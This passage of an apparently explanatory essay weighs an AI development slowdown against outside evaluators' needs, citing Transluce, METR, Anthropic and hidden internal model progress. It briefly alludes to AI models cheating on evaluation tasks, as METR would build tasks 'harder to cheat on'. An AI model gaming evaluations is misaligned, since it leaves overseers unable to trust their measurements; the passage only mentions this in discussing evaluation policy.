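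Evaluators could also use the time for testing. Transluce could follow its six-week study with a longer one before OpenAI's models changed much, and METR could build tasks that are harder to cheat on. But evaluators would see fewer new models each year, so they would get less practice at predicting how a new one will behave. A pause followed by a sudden jump could also leave them with expertise in models that nobody uses anymore.

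Critics can reasonably doubt that companies will slow down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR was still measuring the speed-up at Anthropic when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and any delay postpones any benefits of the next models.

Outsiders could also mistake slower releases for slower progress. Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when METR includes the company's unreleased models. If companies kept improving their internal models but released fewer of them, progress would appear to slow to evaluators without inside access, and their knowledge would fall further behind. To check whether a slowdown was real, a government would need people who could interpret a company's internal training data.
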